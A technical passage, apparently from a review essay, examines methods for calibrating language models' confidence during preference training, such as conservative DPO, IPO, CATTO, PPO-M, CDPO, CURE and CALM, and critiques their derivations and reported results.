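Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO every time. The film-review test also suits the robust method, because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The clean preference was therefore nearly certain and pushing towards certainty was appropriate, whereas human judgements of taste are often evenly divided. Smoothing helped in another part of the experiment, where the researchers fitted a separate reward model to the flipped labels and then used PPO. It raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, though the robust version reached 0.94.

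### One noise rate for every pair

Both corrections assume that labels on all pairs are equally unreliable. *RE-PO* criticises this assumption and lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and low-effort work as sources of noise. Each of these affects some pairs more than others. Honest disagreement, which is not an error, varies even more between pairs.

Suppose a model memorises its training pairs, and a quarter of the labels go against the majority. Setting $\varepsilon=0.25$ holds the model's confidence at 0.75 on every pair, which is right on average but 25 points too low for pairs on which everyone agrees and 25 points too high for evenly divided pairs. The ECE over all pairs could be close to zero, because these errors cancel when the pairs fall into the same bin, but the model would no longer distinguish clear cases from close calls.

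If several people judge each pair, the developer can use the share who prefer a response as that pair's target. If 7 of 10 people prefer it, the target is 0.7. This uses the smoothed formula, but the target comes from evidence about the pair, and the loss is ordinary log loss on the ten labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO as the main existing method that accepts such soft labels.

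Common advice on noisy data can make it harder to calibrate a model on close calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests robust DPO when 15% of labels are wrong, but also recommends removing pairs with less than 70% agreement. That filter removes many mislabelled pairs, but also the pairs from which a model would learn to predict an even split. A model trained on the rest may be well calibrated on clear cases and overconfident on cases like those the filter removed.

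### IPO and the weighting of difficult pairs

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses memorised pairs by replacing log loss with squared error. In the notation above, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(u-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Under DPO, a pair with one label pushes the score towards infinity, where the KL penalty has almost no influence. Under IPO, the loss is lowest at a score of 1/2 and rises on both sides. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability gap therefore stops at 5 nats, compared with 22 under smoothing by 0.1. The logistic function converts a score of 1/2 to a pair probability of 0.62, so IPO limits memorised pairs about as much as smoothing by 0.38 would.

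IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, however, so its forecast is the score plus 1/2, not the logistic function of the score. This is because the best score is $\eta-\frac12$ when a share $\eta$ of people prefer the first response. The IPO loss is the squared error of this forecast, which is a proper score like the Brier score. IPO strikes a different balance between the pair forecast and the size of the change to the model. In the exam example, IPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the correct forecast of 0.667 for A against B. Its confidence in A is 64%, which is better than with smoothing by 0.1 but still 24 points too high.

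Mislabelled pairs can have unbounded influence under IPO, even though its target is bounded, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the size of the error. The DPO weight on a pair, by contrast, never exceeds 1. IPO avoids large gradients only while scores stay near their targets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore gives an incorrect reason for recommending IPO when the noise rate is unknown, namely that mislabelled pairs have bounded influence. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, IPO reached an average reward of 0.82, below plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure how well IPO's forecasts matched the preferences.

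Focal loss has a more serious problem with wrong labels. In image classification, hard examples are mostly correctly labelled, so it makes sense to concentrate on them. In preference data, a pair that contradicts the model may simply have the wrong label. *ROPO* (2024) raises this concern about DPO itself, which gives such pairs a higher weight. If the recorded winner has a probability of 0.2 in one pair and 0.8 in another, DPO gives the first pair 4 times the weight of the second, and focal loss with $\gamma=3$ gives it about 150 times the weight.

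FocalPO, a 2025 variant of DPO, is named after focal loss but reverses its weighting, giving more weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. This may reduce the influence of wrong labels. But focal loss curbs overconfidence by giving confident examples less weight, so its calibration results are not evidence that FocalPO improves calibration.

### Ratios and absolute probabilities

One objection to every loss of this kind is that DPO constrains only the relative probability of two responses, so both can lose probability during training, and smoothing the pair probability does not prevent this. The objection is sound if confidence means the probability of a token or of a whole response, because a regulariser on pairs cannot calibrate a quantity that the loss leaves unconstrained.

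Option confidence, however, is itself built from ratios:

$$\hat p_A=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}+\dfrac{\pi_\theta(C\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}+\dfrac{\pi_\theta(D\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}}.$$

If the preference pairs compare the letters with one another, as in the exam example, the loss determines every ratio in the formula, given the reference model. So drift in absolute probabilities is no reason to think a preference loss can't calibrate multiple-choice answers. The obstacles are $\beta$, the reference model and, in ordinary preference data, the lack of pairs that compare letters.

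### What would justify the borrowing

For pairs of answer letters, the condition is exact. Let $p_i$ be the true chance that letter $i$ is correct, and suppose the recorded winner is always the correct letter. The model's option confidences equal the true chances only if the regularised loss has its minimum at

$$u_{ij}=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid x)}\right]$$

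for every pair of letters. With an uninformed reference, the regulariser would have to shrink the correct preference score by a factor of exactly $\beta$. With a calibrated reference, it would have to shrink the score to zero, so that the model learned nothing from the pairs. Neither a fixed $\varepsilon$ nor a fixed $\gamma$ does this, and nothing about annotators' disagreement indicates how strong the regulariser should be.

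For ordinary pairs of long responses, a calibration regulariser works only if softening the preference scores also softens the model's log-odds between answer letters on new questions, and by an amount that matches its overconfidence there. Xiao and colleagues' account of preference collapse makes the transfer plausible, because they argue that an exaggerated preference between responses carries over to answer letters. Whether the amount is right has to be tested, so a developer would have to choose $\varepsilon$ by measuring calibration on questions with known answers. The developer could instead use those questions to fit a temperature, with no risk to the rest of the training.

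These calculations also describe fully trained models, while real preference training often stops much earlier. Im and Li analyse a limited number of training steps for this reason in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, but they study how well the learned preferences generalise, not whether the confidence is right. When training stops early, a regulariser with the wrong optimum could in principle still help by slowing the growth of the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues had models trained on the same data with plain, conservative and robust DPO. Testing those models on multiple-choice questions and recording their letter probabilities would have shown whether the choice of loss affects confidence in an answer.

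## Training answer confidence alongside preferences

A regulariser on the pair probability reaches the model's confidence in its answers only indirectly. A developer can instead leave the preference loss alone and add a second term that acts on that confidence:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The first term depends on which response people prefer, and the second on whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies. This works only if the second term is lowest when the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and if the training data include some label for whether an answer is right.

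Some methods use uncertainty in DPO without training the model's answer confidence. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) extract a small graph of the reasoning in each response, estimate how uncertain the graph is, and give uncertain pairs less weight. They say they use uncertainty "not to estimate calibrated probabilities per se", and no term in their loss compares the model's confidence with its accuracy.

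### How CATTO works

CATTO, short for Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective, adds such a term to DPO. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, argue that DPO constrains only the relative probability of two responses, so something else must hold the absolute probabilities in place. They build the term in four steps:

1. At each token position, take the probability $c$ of the model's first choice. Let $Z$ be 1 if that choice matches the token in the training response and 0 if it does not. The gap between confidence and correctness is $|c-Z|$.
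2. If the first choice is right with probability $z$, the average gap is $z(1-c)+(1-z)c$.
3. Since $z$ is unknown, replace it with a smooth stand-in, $\tilde z=\sigma(p^*-\bar p)$, where $p^*$ is the probability of the token in the training response and $\bar p$ is that of its strongest rival.
4. Average over the tokens of each response and add the results for the chosen and the rejected response to the DPO loss, with $\lambda=0.1$. For the rejected response, use $1-\tilde z$ in place of $\tilde z$.

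If the model gives the recorded token probability 0.6 and the most likely alternative 0.3, the stand-in $\tilde z$ is $\sigma(0.6-0.3)=0.57$. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so $\tilde z$ stays between 0.27 and 0.73 even when the model is certain.

### Measured results

Parikh and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on five tasks: RewardBench 2 posed as four-option questions, CommonsenseQA, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and ANLI), and TL;DR, which asks which of two summaries people preferred. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training responses, which were labeled "chosen" if they reached the right answer and "rejected" otherwise. The trained model reasons before it answers, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its final label.

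The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The cross-entropy variant uses the same stand-in but replaces the linear gap with $-\tilde z\log c-(1-\tilde z)\log(1-c)$, which is lowest at $c=\tilde z$.

| Test | SFT | DPO | DPO + cross-entropy | DPO + CATTO | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 65.4% | 64.1% |
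| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| TL;DR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 73.4% | 73.1% |

CATTO's ECE is 2.22 to 7.61 points below DPO's, with little change in accuracy outside SNLI. It also has a lower ECE than RCFT on all five tests.

Calibration errors are still large after CATTO. If nearly all of the error on CommonsenseQA is overconfidence, CATTO lowered the model's average confidence from about 99% to about 96%, while the model was right 73% of the time. The average ECE on this benchmark was about 25 points both before and after DPO, so DPO did little damage for CATTO to prevent.

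On SNLI, where ECE fell the most, accuracy rose by 3.2 points. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, each additional point of accuracy lowers ECE by about a point, so better answers could account for two fifths of the drop in ECE.

The results also varied a lot between runs. On ANLI, the reported spread in ECE is 5.5 for DPO and 6.7 for CATTO, compared with a gain of 2.2. These figures are standard deviations according to the main text but variances according to the appendix. If they are standard deviations, only the SNLI gain clearly exceeds the noise.

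Parikh and colleagues should have tested simple baselines more thoroughly. Label smoothing during SFT gave an ECE of 15.8 on ANLI, well below CATTO's 22.5, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 42.2. They applied temperature scaling only to the SFT model and sampled answers at the fitted temperature, which changed the answers themselves. They did not fit a temperature to the DPO model's label probabilities, the correction that removed most of the calibration error in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

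### Why the loss favours certainty

The average gap $z(1-c)+(1-z)c$ is a straight line in $c$ with slope $1-2z$, so it is lowest at one end of the range. This is the improper penalty from the introduction to scoring rules. Minimizing it pushes confidence to certainty when $z$ is above one half, and as low as it can go when $z$ is below one half.

Parikh and colleagues justify the gap by proving that the ECE can never exceed it. The proof is correct, but a low upper bound doesn't favour calibration unless calibrated models have low bounds. In the following example they do not:

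| Confidence, when 70% of answers are right | ECE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Moving from honest confidence to certainty lowers the bound by 0.12 but raises the ECE by 0.30. Parikh and colleagues derive the difference between the two, $2\min\{z(1-c),\,c(1-z)\}$, and say that minimising the bound is effectively the same as minimising the ECE if this difference is small or roughly independent of the model. But the difference depends heavily on the model's confidence, falling from 0.42 at honest confidence to zero at certainty.

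In one passage of their appendix, they state that the loss has its only minimum at $c=z$, which cannot be true of a sloping line. In another, they acknowledge that the gap to a yes-or-no outcome drives confidence to 0 or 1, but say that a smooth target solves this because $|c-\tilde z|$ is lowest at $c=\tilde z$. That is true of $|c-\tilde z|$, but the training loss is $\tilde z(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)c$. With $\tilde z=0.7$, raising confidence from 0.7 to 1 increases $|c-\tilde z|$ from 0 to 0.30 but lowers the training loss from 0.42 to 0.30. In a third passage, they give the slope of the training loss as $1-2\tilde z$, which does not depend on $c$, so minimizing the loss does not make confidence settle at $\tilde z$.

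The stand-in changes as the model's probabilities change, but the loss can still favor overconfidence. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first is right 70% of the time. On chosen responses, the average CATTO loss is 0.48 if the model gives the first token a probability of 0.7, and 0.41 if it gives that token a probability of 1.

Another argument in the appendix is that the linear gap is more robust than squared error, which an extreme outlier can pull arbitrarily far from the truth. Here the stand-in lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so extreme outliers cannot occur.

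### What counts as a correct token

For the final label, "correct" means that the answer is right. For the other tokens in a chosen response, it means that the model would have written the same token as DeepSeek-R1, although many others may be just as good. CATTO reverses the target for a rejected response, counting its tokens as wrong because the response ended in the wrong answer.

In the rejected sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is false, but the loss lowers the model's confidence in each word it would have predicted. Where the model would have predicted a different word, the loss raises its confidence in that alternative, whether or not it is true. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of a whole response may not break down into the correctness of its tokens.

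Some of these errors cancel. If the chosen response also begins "The capital of Australia is", the chosen and rejected terms for those words add up to 1 whatever the model's confidence, so they have no effect on training when the responses are equally long. The terms do affect training after the responses diverge.

The added term could in principle also disturb the preferences. Parikh and colleagues prove that it cannot reverse a preference if $\lambda$ is less than twice the smallest preference-score lead divided by the length of the response. With $\lambda=0.1$ and responses of 300 tokens, every lead would have to exceed 15. Every lead is zero when training starts, so the guarantee is of little use in practice.

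### Possible sources of the gain

An improper loss can still improve an overconfident model if training stops well before the minimum. CATTO's pressure on a token's log-probability is also at most $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so it does little to push an already confident model further.

A real improvement would most plausibly come from the rejected term at the final label. This term lowers the model's confidence in B when a flawed chain of reasoning ends in B, while the chosen term raises it when the chain is sound. If the model can recognise some flawed reasoning, its confidence should become a better guide to which answers are right.

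In one experiment, Parikh and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence. On SNLI, compared with using a single answer, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 82.8% with CATTO but lowered it from 75.4% to 68.5% with DPO. The selection depends on the order of the confidences, not their level, so the result shows that CATTO improved the ranking, at least on this test.

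DPO also trained for longer, making six passes through its data, while CATTO made two passes through 500 pairs. Less preference training moves a model less far from the SFT model, but that alone would not explain an ECE below the SFT model's, unless the calibration gains came early and later training undid them. The cross-entropy variant, which also used 500 pairs, achieved about three quarters of CATTO's average gain, so most of the benefit does not depend on the linear loss. Running plain DPO for two passes on the same 500 pairs would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of shorter training, but Parikh and colleagues do not report such a run.

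### A proper score in the same place

The flaw in CATTO's derivation doesn't count against training confidence during alignment. On an exam, the answer key can replace the stand-in, and a proper scoring rule can replace the linear gap. Parikh and colleagues reject the raw outcome $Z$ as a target because it cannot supply a gradient, but $Z$ only has to be a fixed label, because the gradient comes through the model's confidence, as in ordinary log loss.

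The earlier exam example shows how much the choice of score matters. In that example, the reference model is uninformed, $\beta=0.1$, and A is right on 40% of the questions. The table shows where training converges when each term is added to DPO.

| Added term | Confidence in A | Pair probability, A against B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.667 |
| Linear gap to the outcome, $\lambda=0.1$ | 99.7% | 0.666 |
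| Log loss on the letter, $\lambda=0.1$ | 48% | 0.526 |
| Log loss on the letter, $\lambda=1$ | 41% | 0.518 |

The linear gap pushes confidence in A down here because A is right less than half the time. But its gradient fades as confidence approaches 1, and the DPO loss outweighs it. A small weight on log loss brings confidence close to the correct 40%.

With this $\beta$ and this reference, a model with calibrated answers has a pair probability of 0.517, well below the true 0.667. No choice of $\lambda$ can avoid this, so the developer has to decide whether the answer confidence or the pair probability should be right.

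### Reward models and confident wording

Other methods train the confidence a model states in its response. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to end each response with a line such as "Confidence: 8", on a scale from 0 to 10.

They first tested whether reward models favour high numbers. They took about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, and attached random scores of 7–10 or 0–3 to the responses. One reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, gave these results:

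| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no confidence stated | Preferred the chosen response 2,737 to 231 |
| Same chosen response, high against low confidence | Preferred high confidence 2,884 to 89 |
| Same rejected response, high against low confidence | Preferred high confidence 2,598 to 374 |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | Preferred the rejected response 1,754 to 1,198 |

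Favouring high confidence is reasonable when a response is good, but it rewards overconfidence when the response is bad. In the last comparison, adding a few characters reversed the model's overall preference. A DPO-trained model, used as a reward model, had a weaker form of the same bias, preferring high confidence on rejected responses 1,755 to 1,222.

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues fine-tune it on four versions of each pair, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, each with high confidence $h$ and low confidence $l$:

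$$\mathcal L_{\text{CRM}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

This trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Before the training, the Llama reward model preferred high confidence on 2,785 rejected responses and low confidence on 177. Afterward, the counts were 1,127 and 1,855. Its accuracy on responses without a stated confidence barely changed.

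PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

High confidence thus raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers that of a below-average one.

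The table gives the ECE of the stated confidence for Llama3-8B. "PPO with prompts" uses prompts that request confidence during training but keeps the original reward model. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the only dataset on which the model reasoned before answering.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
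| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.155 |

The comparison between PPO with and without prompts is the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. When stating higher confidence could raise the reward, the ECE rose in nine of Llama's twelve test settings. The results for Mistral-7B were mixed.

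Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration relative to SFT, but in their full results it raised the ECE in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13.

PPO-M and PPO-C did not reduce conversation quality much. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades responses out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

However, neither method trains a model to state the right level of confidence. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, like CATTO's gap. Suppose 70% of a model's responses score a point above average and the rest score a point below, and the model cannot tell which are which. Stating 0.7 earns an average bonus of 0.16, while stating 1 earns 0.40. Under PPO-M, the ideal reward model gives a larger reward for high confidence than for low confidence whenever a response of that kind is chosen more than half the time,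 so a policy that maximises reward also overstates its confidence.

The fall in ECE on CommonsenseQA seems to come mostly from a general lowering of the model's confidence scores. The scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.58 after PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C, where chance is 0.50.

### Pairs that differ only in stated confidence

The same idea works without a separate reward model. Calibrated DPO (CDPO), from Leng and colleagues, adds two kinds of pair to the DPO loss. In one, a chosen response with high confidence is preferred to the same response with low confidence. In the other, a rejected response with low confidence is preferred to the same response with high confidence. The two classes in the preference task are then two levels of confidence, so the pair probability is about calibration.

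When Mistral-7B answered directly, CDPO lowered its ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Part of the improvement came from the data, since ordinary DPO on the same chosen and rejected responses reached 0.116 and 0.212. On SciQ, ordinary DPO reduced the ECE from 0.085 to 0.015, while CDPO raised it to 0.097. But CDPO also increased the AUROC on SciQ from 0.58 to 0.72, so its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better even though they were less well calibrated.

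CDPO still learns from preferences, so if people choose a fluent but false response, it trains the model to state that response with high confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses facts as the label instead. Its method, CURE, has a model break a long answer into single claims and state a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. An automatic checker compares every claim with evidence from the web. A larger language model then rewrites the confidences and the reasoning behind them, but not the claims. Supported claims get more than 0.8, unsupported ones get close to 0, and those with inconclusive evidence get about 0.5. DPO then trains the model with the rewritten version as chosen and the original as rejected.

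The two responses in each pair make the same claims and differ only in how well their confidence fits the facts. This removes the mismatch between preference and correctness, but $\beta$ still distorts the model's confidence. If 70% of a certain kind of claim are true, about 70% of the pairs favour high confidence, about 30% favour low confidence, and none favours a confidence of 0.7. At $\beta=0.1$, with a reference model that states high and low confidence equally often, a fully trained model would state high confidence about 4,800 times as often as low.

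Liu and Wang's results on FactBench, a test of long factual answers, fit this picture. After training on the confidence pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, but its ECE went from 0.157 to 0.159 and its Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214. The model became better at telling true claims from false ones, but its confidence scores did not become more accurate. On biographies, ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.195, while the share of correct claims rose from 49% to 65%.

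### Rewards built on proper scoring rules

Reinforcement learning can use a proper score directly. As Liu and Wang describe it, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. With $z=1$ for a correct answer, $z=0$ for a wrong one and a stated confidence of $p$, such a reward is

$$r=z+1-(z-p)^2.$$

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 1.49 when the model states a confidence of 0.7 and 1.40 when it states 1. For an answer that is right with probability $q$, the highest average reward is $1+q^2$. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly, so in principle it does not have to trade accuracy for calibration.

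Liu and Wang adapted this reward to long answers by summing it over all the claims and subtracting a small penalty for each one. They report that about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. They attribute this to the training signal, because sampled answers differ far more in how many claims are correct than in how well the confidences match correctness. However, they trained with GRPO. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that GRPO can produce overconfidence even with a proper reward unless one normalisation step is removed, so the reward itself may not be the cause.

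They conclude that joint training fails and that training on confidence pairs first, then separately on accuracy, works better. Their full method did have a higher AUROC, at 0.667 against at most 0.621 for joint training. But three of the four joint runs had better Brier scores, where lower is better, at 0.181 to 0.192 against 0.195 for the full method. All of these Brier scores are poor, since a model that stated 0.84 for every claim, roughly its overall accuracy, would score about 0.13.

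### The label each method needs

| Method | Confidence it trains | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CATTO | Token probabilities | Chosen and rejected responses |
| PPO-M and CDPO | Stated number | Chosen and rejected responses |
| PPO-C | Stated number | Reward-model scores |
| CURE's confidence pairs | Stated number for each claim | A fact check of each claim |
| Brier-score reward | Stated number | Whether the answer is correct |
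| Log loss on the letter | Letter probabilities | An answer key |

CATTO, PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO use labels that developers already have, so they are easy to add to ordinary preference training. But those labels record which response people preferred, which may not be the correct one. CATTO's experiments avoided this problem on four of the five tasks by using an answer key or another fixed label to choose the preferred responses, so those results do not show how CATTO would perform on ordinary human comparisons. Where their datasets had quality scores, Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality.

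A developer with an answer key can apply log loss to the answer letter during alignment. Open-ended responses have no key, and fact-checking every claim takes a lot of work. Fact-checking also makes the trained confidence depend on the checker. If the checker cannot find evidence for a true but obscure claim, CURE trains the model to express less confidence in it.

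## Do the gains hold on new tests and free-form answers?

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from the researchers who invented them. Two 2026 papers retested the older retraining methods. Jin and colleagues retrained the same four models with CFT, which trains an aligned model on exam answers. CFT left three of them worse calibrated than no correction did. Jin and colleagues also measured calibration on free-form answers. Parikh and colleagues compared CATTO with RCFT, the version of CFT with a calibration penalty.

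### How CALM works

Jin and colleagues ran CFT as a baseline for their own method, CALM (Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization). CALM extends temperature scaling by giving every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and its own shift $l_y$:

$$f(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_y/\tau_y+l_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau_k+l_k}}.$$

Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so CALM has about 256,500 numbers to adjust instead of one. It trains in two nested loops. The inner loop changes the model's weights $\theta$ to fit the training answers. The outer loop changes the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy $H$ of the predictions on $m$ held-out inputs $x_i^v$, which makes the model less confident:

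$$\max_{\tau,\,l}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}H\bigl(f(\cdot\mid x_i^v)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\ \text{minimising}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Solving the inner problem from scratch for every outer step would cost too much, so CALM approximates it:

1. Copy the model and train the copy on the answers for 20 steps.
2. Measure how far the original's loss on the answers exceeds the copy's.
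3. Update the original's weights, temperatures and shifts in a direction that raises entropy, corrected where necessary so that the excess loss keeps shrinking.

Entropy does not measure accuracy, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. Jin and colleagues expect the model to pass through a well-calibrated point as it moves from overconfidence to underconfidence. To find that point, they try several learning rates and keep the one with the lowest conf-ECE, provided the model retains at least 80% of its original accuracy. Selecting the learning rate this way requires correct answers, although the outer loop does not.

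The two loops can also cancel each other out. If the outer loop doubles every temperature, the inner loop can double the logits, which leaves the predictions unchanged. A model flexible enough to fit the training answers under any temperatures would gain nothing from CALM on similar questions. Any benefit must come from stopping before that fit is complete, or from how the changes carry over to new questions.

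### Re-running CFT

The table compares the conf-ECE that Xiao and colleagues published in 2025 with the figures from Jin and colleagues. In both papers, the CFT training and test questions came from the same exams.

| Model | Uncorrected, 2025 | Uncorrected, 2026 | CFT, 2025 | CFT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.195 | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.239 |
| Olmo | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.054 | 0.237 |
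| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.335 | 0.065 | 0.245 |

CFT's error on Llama is ten times larger in the later paper. Four of the five researchers behind that paper also worked on the earlier one, but they do not comment on the difference. The two papers used these settings:

| Setting | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Questions per update | 2 | 16 |
| Training questions | 3,000 | 2,000 or 3,000 (the paper gives both) |
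| Rank of the added weights | 128 | 64 |
| Exams | MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA | The same three and ARC-Challenge |
| Calibration term | None | A thousandth of the weight of the answer loss |

The calibration term is probably too small to matter. The learning rate is a more likely explanation because it is 20 times higher. But larger batches meant 8 to 12 times fewer updates, so the total change to the weights may have been only about twice as large.

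The results look like overfitting. Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 72% after CFT, but its average confidence was about 96% if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Jin and colleagues also trained the models with a form of label smoothing, at the same learning rate and for the same five passes. Instead of 1, the target for the right letter was the model's accuracy at its level of confidence. Llama's conf-ECE was then 0.050, and only Mistral's stayed high, at 0.190. A target below 1 prevents a model from becoming certain of the answers it memorises, so memorisation probably caused much of CFT's calibration error.

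None of this explains the uncorrected figures, which involve no retraining. Both papers link to the same public copy of each model. Adding ARC-Challenge to the test does not explain the figures either. In 2025, Mistral's ECE was 0.201 on the exams and 0.132 on ARC. Pooling two sets of questions cannot raise the ECE above the larger of their separate values, but the 2026 figure is 0.335. Mistral's accuracy also fell to 59.8%, below its earlier scores on both the exams and ARC. With 2,000 questions, chance accounts for only about one percentage point of that drop. The cause could be the prompt, the numerical precision or the way the experimenters read off the letter probabilities, but Jin and colleagues do not give their prompt.

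The low errors reported for CFT in 2025 therefore depend on a recipe that did not carry over to a similar experiment by largely the same team. Anyone who uses CFT should check the result on questions held out from training.

### Temperatures from another domain

Temperature scaling did much better than CFT in the same experiments, as long as the temperature was fitted on similar exam questions. Jin and colleagues also fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions with responses, and applied them to the exams.

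| Model | Uncorrected conf-ECE | Temperature from exams | Resulting conf-ECE | Temperature from Alpaca | Resulting conf-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| Olmo | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

Llama's temperature from Alpaca was below 1, so it made an already overconfident model more confident. If Llama gives one letter a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, the exam temperature lowers the 0.70 to 0.45, while the Alpaca temperature raises it to 0.93.

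Jin and colleagues conclude that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. That is true here, but Alpaca is an extreme choice because it differs from the exams in format as well as subject. They do not say how they converted its responses so that a temperature could be fitted. To test label smoothing, they made multiple-choice questions from Alpaca in which the right answer was always A and the wrong ones were trivial, and they rejected that test as invalid. If they fitted the temperatures on those questions, a value below 1 is unsurprising, because sharper confidence lowers log loss when a model is nearly always right.

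Temperatures transfer better between sets of lettered questions. In the 2025 experiments, a temperature fitted on the exams lowered the conf-ECE of all four models on ARC by 0.016 to 0.063. The RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested also needed roughly the same temperature on three evaluations. A few hundred questions in the right format are therefore more useful for fitting a temperature than thousands of ordinary instructions.

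### CALM's own results

For CALM's main test, Jin and colleagues used the same difficult transfer, training each model on Alpaca and testing it on the exams. They then repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Model | Uncorrected | CFT | CALM | CALM, mean and standard deviation | Change in accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | −2.4 points |
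| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | +0.3 points |
| Olmo | 0.112 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | −0.8 points |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | −8.2 points |

The gains for Vicuna and Olmo are small but stable. Llama's average gain of 0.068 is smaller than the spread between runs. Mistral's error fell by more than half on average, but its accuracy fell by eight points.

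The comparison with CFT is uneven. CFT is designed to train on exam answers, so running it on Alpaca amounts to ordinary instruction fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also chose from 12 combinations of learning rates for each model when using CALM, but used a single fixed setting for CFT on the multiple-choice tests. The conf-ECE values they list for the chosen combinations match their published test results, and they mention no separate set of questions for making the choice. If they used the test questions to choose, the results overstate CALM's performance.

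They also claim that no fixed entropy penalty can match the two loops, but they tried only two weights, 0.00001 and 0.000001. Even over Llama's whole vocabulary, entropy cannot exceed 11.8, so the larger weight could change the loss by at most 0.00012. They didn't test a penalty large enough to matter.

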